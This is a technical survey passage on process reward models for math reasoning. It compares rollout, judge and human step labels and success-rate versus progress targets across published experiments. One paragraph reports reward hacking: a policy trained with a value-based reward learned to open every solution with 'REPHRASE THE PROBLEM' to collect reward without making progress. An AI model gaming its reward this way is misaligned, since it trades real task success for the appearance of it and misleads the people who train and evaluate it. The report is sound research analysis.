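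Even with the solutions fixed, the result depends on the judge and completer used. The judge had 72 billion parameters but was not given the reference answer, which is used to produce the rollout labels. When Zhang and colleagues tested the judge itself on ProcessBench, it reached an F1 of 61.2%, compared with 46.5% for the PRM trained on its labels. The judge can write out an analysis before deciding, while the PRM is a much smaller model that must score each step in a single pass. The PRM's result therefore depends on both the accuracy of the labels and how well the PRM learned from them.

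Human labels differ from the other sets in several ways at once:

- **Problems.** PRM800K covers at most 12,000 problems, all from MATH, while Qwen's set draws on a much larger collection.
- **Solutions.** GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, and OpenAI selected many of them because they were convincing but wrong. Qwen models wrote those in Qwen's set.
- **Size.** PRM800K supplied less than a third as many training samples as Qwen's set.

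The difference in size should have hurt the human-labelled model, so it can't explain that model's lead in error location. Selecting convincing wrong solutions may well have helped, since they give a PRM many subtle errors to learn from. In best-of-8, the Qwen data had an advantage because related models wrote both the training and test solutions. This could explain why the human labels scored 0.4 points below the judge labels. Of the two sets whose solutions came from outside the Qwen family, PRM800K did better than Math-Shepherd on both tests.

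Human experts marked the errors in ProcessBench's test solutions, so the benchmark is at least independent of the judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that using judges from the same family for both training and testing makes the test circular.

### Reward models and value models

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to the difference between reward models, which judge the current step, and value models, which predict success. Unlike the correctness of the current step, success also depends on later steps and on the model that writes them. They argue that a PRM trained on rollout labels becomes a value model, so it makes mistakes when used to judge steps.

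Part of this is a matter of definition, which no experiment can settle. Li and colleagues define the process reward as the probability of eventual success. They point out that a PRM guiding a search must evaluate a partial solution before seeing how it continues, and they want its score to describe the whole partial solution, not just the latest step. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue instead that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and should not depend on the policy. They treat a low label on a correct step as noise, whereas under Li and colleagues' definition the label may accurately reflect the completer's low chance of success.

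The comparison on the same 860,000 solutions supports the claim that rollout labels are a poor substitute for correctness labels, and so does a direct check of the labels. Xie and colleagues used seven Qwen models to produce any-success labels for steps in PRM800K's test set, and these agreed with the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. Among the general-purpose completers, agreement was 61.0% with 7 billion parameters and 63.1% with 32 billion. This small difference isn't surprising, because a larger completer fails less often from correct steps but also repairs more mistakes.

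The results also depend on how accurately each procedure estimates its target. If only the mismatch of targets mattered, judge labels should also have beaten rollout labels on GSM8K, where they clearly lost. Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of a value, and a judge misses some errors. More rollouts would improve the estimate, but it would still measure value rather than correctness, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain.

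The results also do not show that rollout values are a bad target for other purposes. ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can find the first wrong step, so it favours correctness labels, just as best-of-N favours rollout labels. Neither test measures how well a PRM predicts success from an unfinished solution, which is what rollout labels are meant for. Zhang and colleagues themselves think value models are well suited to search, because always taking the step most likely to be correct can lead to a dead end, and a prediction of future success could help avoid one.

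### Replications and challenges, 2025 and 2026

Later studies trained PRMs on other label sets, again starting from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models. One of them, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), includes both human and judge labels.

| Study | Labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Math-Shepherd rollouts | 27.8 |
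| Xie and colleagues | New rollouts, 128,000 solutions | 30.4 |
| Jia and colleagues | Final answers only, Math-Shepherd solutions | 40.2 |
| Duan and colleagues | Human, PRM800K | 56.0 |
| Ding and colleagues | Selected and adjusted rollouts, 197,000 solutions | 59.1 |
| Duan and colleagues | Stronger judge, 100,000 solutions | 67.3 |

The Math-Shepherd result is within about a point of the 28.9% that Zhang and colleagues originally reported, and the PRM800K result is within half a point of their 56.5%. Duan and colleagues also tested another group's PRM trained on PRM800K, which scored 57.5%.

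Xie and colleagues' PRM, trained on new any-success labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rollouts, also failed on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, it located 12.6% of the errors and accepted 60.1% of the error-free solutions. It gave fewer false alarms than the PRM trained on Qwen's 860,000 solutions but was no better at finding errors.

#### Rollout labels that match human labels

Ding and colleagues challenge the idea that rollout labels must be much worse than human ones. They used no human or judge labels, and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters labelled about half of their data. They first had the completer write 64 or 128 solutions to each MATH training problem to estimate Q_0, its chance of solving the problem from scratch, and kept only problems with a high Q_0. They added solutions with right answers to the training set as error-free, without further rollouts. For solutions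 with wrong answers, they ran eight rollouts from every step and marked the first step from which none succeeded as the error.

Because a good completer often places the error too late, they lowered the labels of the steps just before that point. Instead of 1, each of the two preceding steps got

min(Q_t / Q_0, 1),

where both values are estimates from samples. If the completer solves a problem 80% of the time from scratch but only 20% of the time after step t, the label is 0.25. The division partly corrects for the completer's ability. It also makes the label a relative of the progress target, since it compares the completer's chances after the step with its chances at the start.

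The resulting PRM beat the one trained on PRM800K by 2.6 points on average. It led on the easier subsets, GSM8K (80.9% against 68.2%) and MATH (65.3% against 62.6%), but trailed by 4.8 points on OlympiadBench and was practically equal on Omni-MATH. It still raised many false alarms on hard problems, accepting only 47.8% of error-free OlympiadBench solutions. But better use of rollouts removed the gap in the average score, so it is hard to treat the 40.1% in the original experiment as the limit of what rollout labels can achieve.

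Ding and colleagues also reran best-of-8 on four benchmarks, scoring each solution by its lowest step. Their PRM reached 70.1%, PRM800K 69.3%, the majority vote 68.7% and Math-Shepherd 68.3%. The human-labelled PRM800K model beat the majority vote in this rerun, although it had lost to it in the original experiment.

Xie and colleagues got a similar average F1, 57.4%, but used a judge to correct some of the rollout labels.

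#### Math-Shepherd without its step labels

Jia and colleagues kept the Math-Shepherd solutions but threw away the step labels, leaving only whether each final answer was right. Their PRM estimates a probability of error p_t for every prefix, and training combines these into one probability for the whole solution:

p = Σ_t w_t · p_t, with w_t = exp(p_t / α) / Σ_j exp(p_j / α).

The weighted sum includes every prefix but gives more weight to those that look wrong. It approaches the highest p_t as α shrinks and the average as α grows. Training on the highest p_t alone did not work, because the PRM then gave meaningful scores only at the last step and became an ORM in practice.

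The F1 of 40.2% is 12.4 points higher than Jia and colleagues got from the rollout labels on the same solutions. They chose α by its result on ProcessBench's MATH subset, which could have helped their method, but its average advantage on the other three subsets is still 10.6 points. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the base, their method scored 37.6% and the rollout labels 21.8%. For locating errors, then, training on final answers with this method, without any step labels, worked better than training on Math-Shepherd's step labels. The method changes the training objective as well as the labels, so the comparison doesn't measure label accuracy alone.

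A smaller experiment suggests why human labels still do better. Jia and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model on 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, using only the human verdict on each whole solution, not the position of any error. With a suitable α, the model performed almost as well as a PRM trained on all the step labels. Human labels may therefore be valuable largely because they identify which solutions contain an error, including those that a check of the final answer would miss.

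#### Judge labels that beat human labels

A later experiment by Duan and colleagues reversed the lead of human labels over judge labels. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write one solution to each of 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection. The judge was QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model trained to reason at length before answering. The PRM trained on its labels scored 67.3%, 11.3 points above the one they trained on PRM800K's human labels.

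They attribute the improvement to the variety of problems. This is plausible, but they also changed the judge and the source of the solutions. The original Qwen set was also varied, yet its judge labels led to an F1 of only 46.5%. If that set contained six to eight solutions per problem, like the team's first set, it covered more than 100,000 problems.

Judge quality is therefore a more likely explanation. On ProcessBench, QwQ-32B scores 81.6% and the earlier judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores 61.2%. The PRMs trained on their labels scored 14.3 and 14.7 points lower than the judges, respectively. Two cases from different datasets are limited evidence, but they suggest that a better judge leads to a better PRM. If so, how human and judge labels ranked in the original experiment depended on the judge available at the time.

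Duan and colleagues later used their PRM to select the solutions for which its predictions were least certain from a pool of more than a million. Training it further on QwQ-32B's labels for about 563,000 of them raised its F1 to 75.0%. They estimate that QwQ-32B generates about 1,900 tokens to judge a solution, while eight rollouts from every step take about 22,000. If a 7-billion-parameter model generates the rollouts, the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in tokens, because each QwQ-32B token takes several times as much computation.

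## Turning rollouts into labels: any success, success rate or ranking

Eight rollouts from a step give a count of successes between 0 and 8, and researchers must choose how to turn that count into a label. They can use an any-success label as a rough check of the step's correctness, or a success-rate label as an estimate of its rollout value. Another option is to train the PRM only to rank steps correctly. Experiments comparing these options have led to different conclusions.

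### The arithmetic of a few rollouts

If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a sound step in a hard problem, there is a 43% chance (0.9^8) that all eight rollouts fail and the any-success label marks the step as wrong. If the completer recovers 20% of the time from a flawed step in an easier problem, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.8^8) that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds and the label marks the flawed step as right.

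| Rollouts | Sound step (Q = 0.1) marked wrong | Flawed step (Q = 0.2) marked right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 59% |
| 8 | 43% | 83% |
| 16 | 19% | 97% |
| 32 | 3% | 99.9% |

Under the any-success label, extra rollouts make it less likely that a correct step is marked wrong, but more likely that a wrong step is marked correct. Xie and colleagues score each rollout 1 or 0, then write the any-success label as the maximum of these scores and the success rate as their mean. Adding rollouts can raise the maximum but never lower it, while the mean converges to the rollout policy's true success rate.

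With more rollouts, the mean success rates in this example approach 0.1 for the sound step and 0.2 for the flawed one. Both are accurate as values, but they rank the flawed step higher, so no threshold can label the sound step correct and the flawed one incorrect. Estimates from only eight rollouts are also rough, with standard deviations of 0.11 for the sound step and 0.14 for the flawed one.

### Any success against success rate

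Peiyi Wang and colleagues compared any-success and success-rate labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from solutions to GSM8K training problems. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer, any-success labels were right for 86% of the steps at four rollouts. Their accuracy fell with more rollouts, probably because more of the flawed steps reached a correct answer by luck. Success-rate labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew.

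The paper measured closeness by cross-entropy, which penalises a wrong label of exactly 0 or 1 far more than one in between. A success rate of 1/8 on a sound step gives a loss of −log(1/8), or 2.1. An any-success label of 0 on a sound step would give an infinite loss without a cap, and the paper's figures imply a cap of about 14. Extra rollouts make success rates of exactly 0 or 1 rarer, so this measure would improve even if the success rates became no better at separating sound steps from flawed ones.

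The PRMs trained on the two kinds of label picked answers about equally well, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues suggest that the any-success labels were already good enough. Any-success labels are popular partly because they are convenient. Wang and colleagues used them for Math-Shepherd because a language model can learn them with its ordinary training method, by predicting one of two tokens after each step. *Athena* (2025), which trains PRMs for problems that include images, gives the same reason.

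The completer's strength affects both kinds of label. In the Math-Shepherd audit, labels were closer to the human ones when the completer was larger or had trained on the same problems. The 86% figure comes from such a completer. The released dataset used the smaller LLemma-7B with eight rollouts, so its labels may be less accurate.

Luo and colleagues found a larger difference between the labels. They trained PRMs with three objectives on rollouts collected by OmegaPRM's search. The PRM trained on success-rate labels classified 70.1% of individual steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for any-success labels and 64.2% for pairwise training.

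Pairwise training compares two alternative next steps from the same prefix. If p and q are their success rates, and both are above zero, the PRM learns to prefer the first step with probability

(1 + p − q) / 2.

For success rates of 7/8 and 2/8, this is 0.81. The value of the shared prefix cancels out of p − q, so the PRM learns which of the two steps makes more progress. The comparison does not relate the scores at one prefix to those at another, which may explain why pairwise training did poorly on a test of whether a single step is right.

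The 70.1% is hard to interpret because Luo and colleagues don't explain, in the main text or the appendices, how they labelled the steps in their test set, a small one built from problems in the MATH test split. If people labelled the steps, then training on success rates produced a PRM that was better at predicting correctness. If the labels came from rollouts, with a step counted as correct above some success rate, the PRM trained to predict success rates had an advantage on the test. Luo and colleagues also don't give the size of the test set, so readers can't estimate the sampling error.

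### Qwen's comparison and the threshold

Zhang and colleagues came to favour any-success labels. In their first trial, any-success and success-rate labels gave the same F1 on ProcessBench, but any-success labels scored higher in best-of-8, with 65.5% against 64.4%. Most of that difference came from OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

They then made a larger set of 3 million training samples, again with eight rollouts per step, and found no clear difference between the two kinds of label. When they kept only the 1.5 million samples for which a judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was, results improved for both kinds, but any-success labels did substantially better on both tests.

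Zhang and colleagues think noise had hidden the difference before. They object to using success rates as labels because a rate below 1 on a correct step makes it harder for the PRM to tell correct steps from flawed ones. They also say that eight rollouts give only a crude estimate of the rate, and that the benefit of running more may not justify the extra compute.

The first trial may not have isolated the effect of the label, because Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for any-success labels and squared error for success rates. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained PRMs with each loss on the same success-rate labels. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model, which Zhang and colleagues also used, the results differed by at most 0.8 points in any test. With a DeepSeek model of the same size, cross-entropy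 scored up to 4.2 points higher. The loss can therefore matter, but it probably made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' trial.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the success rate a step needs to count as correct, training PRMs on the 3 million unfiltered samples with thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8. Results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. The lowest threshold produces the any-success label, since a single success is enough.

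This result is less obvious than it looks. The table shows how often three invented steps would be mislabelled at different thresholds.

| Successes needed out of 8 | Sound step (Q = 0.5) marked wrong | Sound step (Q = 0.1) marked wrong | Flawed step (Q = 0.2) marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 43% | 83% |
| 2 | 4% | 81% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 99.5% | 6% |
| 7 | 96% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

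If the data contained only the first and third of these steps in equal numbers, requiring two successes would mislabel fewer steps than requiring one. The lowest threshold is best when many sound steps have low values, as they do in hard problems. False alarms in this dataset may also do more damage than mislabelling single steps. In the first trial, Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after one labelled wrong. If they did the same here, a false alarm early in a solution removed all the sound steps after it.

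### Learning the order of the steps

In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) propose the Process Q-value Model (PQM), a PRM that learns an order instead of separate labels. They object that the usual cross-entropy loss treats each step on its own, although the steps of a solution depend on one another.

They start from an ideal policy, which usually follows a sound step with another sound step and is more likely to reach the right answer from a sound prefix than from a flawed one. Before such a policy takes a step, it might still get it wrong. Once it has taken the step correctly, that risk is gone, so its chance of success rises with each sound step. After a mistake, each further flawed step is a missed chance to recover, so the chance of success keeps falling. This gives the order

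latest flawed step < … < first flawed step ≪ problem alone < first sound step < … < latest sound step,

where ≪ marks a large gap.

The proof doesn't distinguish useful sound steps from those that lead nowhere. In practice, a sound step can lead to a dead end and lower the solution's chance of success. Li and Li checked the order on 256 solutions by running 32 rollouts per step with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success rates tended to rise along the sound steps. They were generally above 0.5 for sound steps and below 0.15 for flawed ones.

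PQM gives each step a score z, which can be any real number, and gives the problem alone a score of 0. If C is the set of sound steps, the loss is

L = −(1/|C|) · Σ_t log [ exp(z_t) / ( Σ_j exp(z_j) + Σ_w exp(z_w + ζ) ) ].

Here t runs over the problem alone and the sound steps, j runs over the same items up to and including t, and w runs over the flawed steps. To lower the loss, the PRM must score each sound step above the earlier sound steps and above all the flawed steps. The margin ζ raises each flawed step's score within the loss, so the PRM must score flawed steps lower still.

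Suppose one sound step scores 1 and one flawed step scores −1. Without a margin, the fraction for the sound step is 2.72 / (1 + 2.72 + 0.37), or 0.67, and the loss is fairly low. With ζ = 4, the flawed step contributes e³, or 20.1, instead of 0.37. The fraction drops to 0.11, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

Li and Li trained PQM on Math-Shepherd's data, so its ranking of steps comes from any-success labels and the theory, not from measured success rates. PQM therefore doesn't distinguish a step with one success from a step with eight. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems answered correctly when each reward model chose among 128 solutions. All the models started from the same DeepSeek base model, and the PRMs scored a solution by its lowest step score.

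| Policy | ORM | Cross-entropy, any-success labels | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 38.2 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 28.2 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 43.2 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

The paper highlights a rise from 39.8% to 51.4% for Llama, obtained with the margin that worked better for that policy. With the same margin, PQM did worse than cross-entropy for the other two policies. With ζ = 4, PQM beat cross-entropy for all three, by 2.6, 2.0 and 8.0 points. The gap for Llama is large partly because the cross-entropy PRM did worse when it chose among more solutions. It had picked a right answer for 43.6% of problems when it chose among only eight.

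The order alone does not explain PQM's gains. Li and Li also trained PQM without a margin, on a slightly smaller set that left out long solutions. Choosing among 128 solutions, this version scored 36.4%, 28.0% and 46.6% for the three policies, well below cross-entropy for the first two. The wide gap that the margin creates between sound and flawed steps seems to matter at least as much as the rise along the sound steps. The theory also predicts an order among flawed steps, but training on it made results worse at most margins. In Math-Shepherd's data, all steps after the first error are marked wrong without being checked, so the data gives little support for an order among them.

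PQM also improved beam search on MATH500, where accuracy rose from 26.4% to 31.6% for one smaller policy and from 24.2% to 29.2% for another. Li and Li did not use a benchmark to test how well PQM locates errors, but in one of their examples the PQM score drops sharply at the first mistake while the cross-entropy score falls slowly.

They also trained a PRM with squared error on success estimates from a tree search. For two of the three policies, it did much worse than a PRM trained with the same loss on 0-or-1 labels. The tree search added heuristics to the estimates and changed half of the training solutions, so this result is weak evidence about plain success rates.

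### Allowing for the noise in a success rate

The cross-entropy loss treats a success-rate label of 4/8 the same as one of 400/800, although the second is far more reliable. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) argues that the loss already handles uncertainty, since labels near 0.5 produce weaker gradients than labels near 0 or 1. But those gradients are weaker only when the PRM's prediction is near 0.5. The gradient on the PRM's output, before conversion to a probability, is the prediction minus the label. If the PRM predicts 0.95, the gradient is nine times as large for a label of 4/8 as for a label of 8/8.

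#### Borrowing rollouts from the next step

Sun and colleagues try to make the labels less noisy. The success rate over N rollouts from a step has variance Q(1 − Q)/N, where Q is the true probability of success, and this variance is largest at Q = 0.5. They prove that no unbiased estimate based only on those N rollouts can have a lower variance, so reducing it without adding bias requires further information.

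They take it from the next step, which already has rollouts of its own. If the completer and the policy are the same model, the value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes that the policy might reach one step later. The next step's success rate is therefore also an unbiased estimate of the current value, though a noisier one. The new label is a weighted average of the two:

c · K_t/N + (1 − c) · K_(t+1)/N.

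For example, suppose the current value is 0.5 and the values one step later vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. With eight rollouts and c = 0.9, the variance falls from 0.031 to 0.026, about what ten rollouts would give. Sun and colleagues estimate a similar saving. They choose c separately for each step and train the PRM to predict a distribution over possible values.

The method gave modest improvements. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.8% when the DeepSeek-based PRM chose among 32 solutions. With the Qwen base model, accuracy stayed at 29.0% for 32 solutions and rose by at most 1.2 points for other numbers of solutions.

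Mixing in the next step's success rate can also lower the label of a valid step. In the four-step example at the start of this reference, the good substitution had a success rate of 7/8 and the arithmetic slip after it had 2/8. With c = 0.9, the substitution's label falls from 0.875 to 0.8125 because the policy then made a mistake. This is harmless when averaged over many solutions if the aim is to predict success, but it makes the label less accurate if the aim is to judge whether the substitution was valid.

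#### Predicting a value and its reliability

Li and colleagues keep the noisy counts but change what the PRM predicts. Their BetaPRM outputs a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which states how reliable that probability is. Together these define a beta distribution, a bell-shaped or flatter curve over the possible values between 0 and 1. With α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ, the probability of seeing K successes in N rollouts is

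Pr(K) = C(N, K) · B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. Training raises the probability of the count that the rollouts produced.

Suppose BetaPRM predicts μ = 0.5 and all 16 rollouts fail. If κ is very large, the predicted value is effectively fixed at 0.5, and the chance of 16 failures is about 1 in 65,536. If κ = 2, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the chance is 1 in 17. A bad prediction therefore gets a much higher loss when it is made with confidence. An extra loss term also penalises high κ when μ is far from the observed success rate.

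Li and colleagues criticise ordinary training for treating K/N as if it were the true value. But minimising cross-entropy on K/N is already equivalent to maximising the probability of K under a binomial distribution, apart from constants that do not affect training. With the same number of rollouts at every step, using counts therefore adds nothing by itself, and BetaPRM differs from ordinary training because it adds κ.

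BetaPRM was tested on mathematical problems with images, using 16 rollouts per step and four base models. Its best-of-16 accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, was 1.29 to 3.37 points higher than that of PRMs trained by cross-entropy on the same success rates. Error detection hardly changed, with F1 differing by −0.57 to +1.16 points.

Li and colleagues changed the selection rule along with the training. For the ordinary PRM, they chose the solution with the highest average step score. For BetaPRM, they also subtracted a penalty for each step whose score was too uncertain. Some or all of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding uncertain solutions rather than from better values. That would fit the error-detection results, which use no such penalty.

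The reliability estimate is useful in either case. Li and colleagues used it to decide when to stop sampling. They stopped once one solution was safely ahead, and otherwise resumed from uncertain steps. On two base models, this cut generated tokens by 17% to 34% and slightly raised accuracy.

### Why the findings differ

In theory, any-success and success-rate labels teach a PRM to put prefixes in the same order. The success-rate target is Q, and with eight rollouts the any-success target is 1 − (1 − Q)^8, which always rises when Q rises. Two PRMs that learned these targets perfectly would choose the same solution under the last-step or minimum rule and, with suitable thresholds, find the same errors. Real PRMs are imperfect, but the shared order makes it unsurprising that Peiyi Wang and colleagues, who used the minimum rule, saw little difference between the labels, and that Qwen's first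 two PRMs had the same F1.

Multiplying step scores to score a whole solution can make PRMs trained on success rates and on any-success labels rank solutions differently. Suppose every step of a solution has a value of 0.6. The product of the success rates is 0.078 for five steps and 0.006 for ten, so a PRM trained on success rates gives the shorter solution a much higher score. The corresponding any-success scores are all above 0.999, so their products are almost equal. Qwen's best-of-8 test used the product, which may have put the success-rate PRM at a disadvantage.

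The same threshold is also stricter for a success-rate PRM than for an any-success PRM. With eight rollouts, an any-success PRM gives a score of 0.5 when Q is only 0.083, while a success-rate PRM gives 0.5 when Q is 0.5. If Luo and colleagues used 0.5 as the cut-off for both, the any-success PRM accepted many more steps. In Li and Li's check, flawed steps had success rates of up to about 0.15, so the any-success PRM would accept some flawed steps that the success-rate PRM would reject. This could account for part of the success-rate PRM's lead of 6.8 points.

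Filtering explains Qwen's later result more directly. It kept only the samples in which the any-success labels agreed with a judge about the first error, so in these samples any-success labels were close to correctness labels. Filtering did not change the success rates of the steps it kept, so a correct step with three successes in eight rollouts still had a success-rate label of 0.375 rather than 1.

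The threshold experiment is harder to fit with the rest. A success rate of K/8 is the average of eight yes-or-no labels, which require at least one success, at least two, and so on up to eight. With cross-entropy, training on success rates is therefore the same as training on all eight thresholds at once. Zhang and colleagues found that higher thresholds gave worse results on the unfiltered data, so success rates should have done worse than any-success labels there too, but the two were about equal. Noise doesn't fully explain this, because the threshold had a clear effect on the same noisy data. Success rates may carry information that makes up for the bad thresholds, or squared error may behave differently enough from cross-entropy to matter. An experiment could settle this by training on the same rollouts with the same loss, choosing the best threshold and scoring rule for each PRM, and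 testing on human-labelled steps.

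## Progress rewards tested in search, reinforcement learning and error location

Any-success and success-rate labels both describe how promising a solution looks after a step. In October 2024, Setlur and colleagues argued that a reward should also depend on how much the step improved the solution's chances. They wanted more correct answers, so they tested this measure of progress in search and reinforcement learning. Other teams later used progress labels to locate errors, with mixed results.

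### Good positions and good steps

In Setlur and colleagues' beam search, the policy writes three possible next steps for each partial solution. The reward model scores every extended solution, and the search continues from the best N, which form the beam.

The score is usually the rollout value. Setlur and colleagues give an example with a beam of two. A step from the stronger partial solution lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from the weaker one raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and drops the weaker solution entirely. This would happen, for example, if the chances of success started at 0.60 and 0.30, because the steps would change them to 0.55 and 0.50.

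Their remedy is to score each step by

Q^π + α · A^μ,

where Q^π is the rollout value with the policy π as completer, A^μ is the progress measured with a different completer μ, and α sets the weight of progress. They call μ the prover. If one model played both roles in the example, the scores would be 0.55 − 0.05α and 0.50 + 0.20α, so the helpful step would win whenever α was above 0.2.

Preferring the helpful step isn't obviously right. If the values are exact, the policy is more likely to succeed from 0.55 than from 0.50, however it got there. Setlur and colleagues defend the choice as exploration, since a small beam that always follows the highest values may narrow too early to a few starting points. In their experiments, adding progress made the beam more likely to contain at least one right answer.

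The prover should differ from the policy because the policy's own progress adds nothing in reinforcement learning, where the standard algorithm already compares each step with the policy's average result from the same position. The prover must also succeed from some steps and fail from others. A very weak prover fails from almost everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from almost everywhere, so the chance of success changes little at any step for either. For an idealised training update, Setlur and colleagues prove that a prover helps more when its progress varies more among the policy's possible steps, provided that its ranking of those steps doesn't differ too much from the policy's. A prover can therefore be weaker than the policy it helps. One convenient prover is the policy with K attempts, which succeeds if any attempt does. Its value is 1 − (1 − Q^π)^K, the same formula as for an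 any-success label with K rollouts. With K = 4, a step that raises the policy's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the prover's from 0.19 to 0.34, which makes progress on hard problems easier to detect.

### Results in search

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH and used the best-of-4 version of each as its prover. They call a model that predicts the prover's progress a process advantage verifier (PAV). After the beam search, they chose among the finished solutions by predicted value alone.

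| Comparison | What changes | Result with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with the combined reward, against best-of-N with an ORM | Search method and reward | 8–10% more accurate |
| Beam search with the combined reward, against beam search with value | Reward only | About 8 times as compute-efficient |
| Best-of-128 with the combined reward, against best-of-128 with an ORM | Reward model only | About 4% more accurate |

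The first result covers all three policy sizes, and the other two cover only the 9-billion-parameter policy. The commonly cited gain of over 8% includes the effect of searching step by step. About half of the gain remains when the verifier only reranks finished answers. The middle row gives the best evidence about the target because both methods it compares use beam search.

According to the appendix, Setlur and colleagues calculated the best-of-4 prover's values by putting the value model's predictions into the formula above. The progress term therefore uses only the value model's scores for the current prefix and the previous one, so the advantage over value doesn't seem to come from an extra trained model.

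In the appendix, Setlur and colleagues also used each reward partway through a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. The combined reward made fewer mistakes than value alone at every step, especially early on. If the predicted values were exact, no other score could beat them at this task, so the progress term must be making up for errors in the value model. Some of its benefit in search may come from these corrections rather than from exploration.

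The weight α needed little tuning. On held-out problems, 0.5 worked best for the two smaller policies and 0.2 for the largest. For all three, settings between 0.2 and 0.6 improved on rollout value alone. The strength of the prover did matter. For the smallest policy, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When the Gemma models served as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter policy did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

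### Results in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues trained the two smaller policies with either the combined reward or outcome rewards alone. Policies trained with the combined reward reached over 7% higher accuracy, and they matched the accuracy of outcome-only training with about a sixth as many training samples. A fixed 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, even though both soon became stronger than the prover.

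The policies trained with progress rewards also kept more variety in their solutions. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the smaller policy was over 7% more likely to produce at least one right answer than the same-sized policy trained on outcome rewards. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained policy did worse than the original fine-tuned model did before reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that outcome rewards penalise every step of a failed solution, while progress rewards still credit the useful ones.

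The comparison doesn't isolate the progress target, because the combined reward also adds feedback at every step and information from another model. In a closer control, reported in the appendix, Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's progress with its value, making the reward Q^π + α · Q^μ. The policy learned to start every solution with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover still has a high value after this step, so the policy was rewarded for a step that made no progress. When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it rephrased the question, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

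Setlur and colleagues report similar behaviour in several training runs but give no accuracy figures for them. They also note that value and progress would be equivalent in an idealised update that considered every possible next step, because those steps all share the same previous value. In practice, a policy learns from a few sampled steps, and subtracting the previous value makes its updates less noisy.

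The combined reward was also tested on a toy task with almost exact values, which avoids the errors of learned reward models. The policy had to produce a hidden sequence of five numbers. With a medium-strength prover, it reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, while training on outcomes alone was ineffective. However, the prover was built to favour the correct next number, so it gave the policy information that the outcome reward did not.

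Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test whether progress can locate errors. Evidence on that comes from later work by other teams.

### The same solutions with different labels

In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Nakyung Lee, Sangwoo Hong and Jungwoo Lee made the closest controlled comparison of value and progress. They took 80,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd data, labelled them in several ways, and trained a Qwen3-4B model on each set of labels:

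- **Value:** the success rate over eight rollouts by Qwen3-8B.
- **Value plus progress:** the combined formula, with the progress term measured by four rollouts from a smaller prover, Qwen2-1.5B-Math.
- **Contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI):** their new method, which measures how far a step shifts Qwen3-8B's probabilities towards the right answer and away from wrong ones.

For a problem x, a step s, the right answer a and a set of plausible wrong answers b, the CPMI score is

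[log p(a | x, s) − log p(a | x)] − average over b of [log p(b | x, s) − log p(b | x)].

If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, its score is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Computing the score requires only the labelling model's probabilities, not rollouts. Lee and colleagues also tried a version that uses the rollout value for the first step and CPMI for the rest.

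The table gives F1 on ProcessBench, the overall score on PRMBench (another benchmark of step judgements), and best-of-8 accuracy on MATH500. Labelling time is relative to the time needed for the value labels.

| Labels | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH500 | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 | 1.00 |
| Value plus progress | 36.6 | 49.6 | 47.2 | 1.17 |
| CPMI | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 0.16 |
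| CPMI, merged | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4 | 0.30 |

Adding progress raised F1 by 8.9 points. On three of the four ProcessBench subsets, the PRM located more errors and accepted more error-free solutions. On the fourth, MATH, it located more errors (32.2% against 25.9%) but accepted fewer error-free solutions (68.5% against 76.8%).

Some of the improvement may come from extra rollouts rather than from the target. The progress labels used twelve rollouts per step instead of eight, and the extra four came from a model specialised in mathematics. A control with the same twelve rollouts and no progress term would have shown how much the extra four contributed.

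Lee and colleagues also measured how often each PRM scored a sound step above a flawed one on the MATH subset, a comparison that requires no threshold. The rates were nearly the same, at 75.9% for value and 75.7% for value plus progress. This test may understate what progress contributes, because it counts every step after the first error as flawed, even though those steps may not lower the chance of success any further. Still, the result suggests that the gain in F1 depends on where scores fall relative to the threshold, which the team chose to maximize F1 on each dataset.

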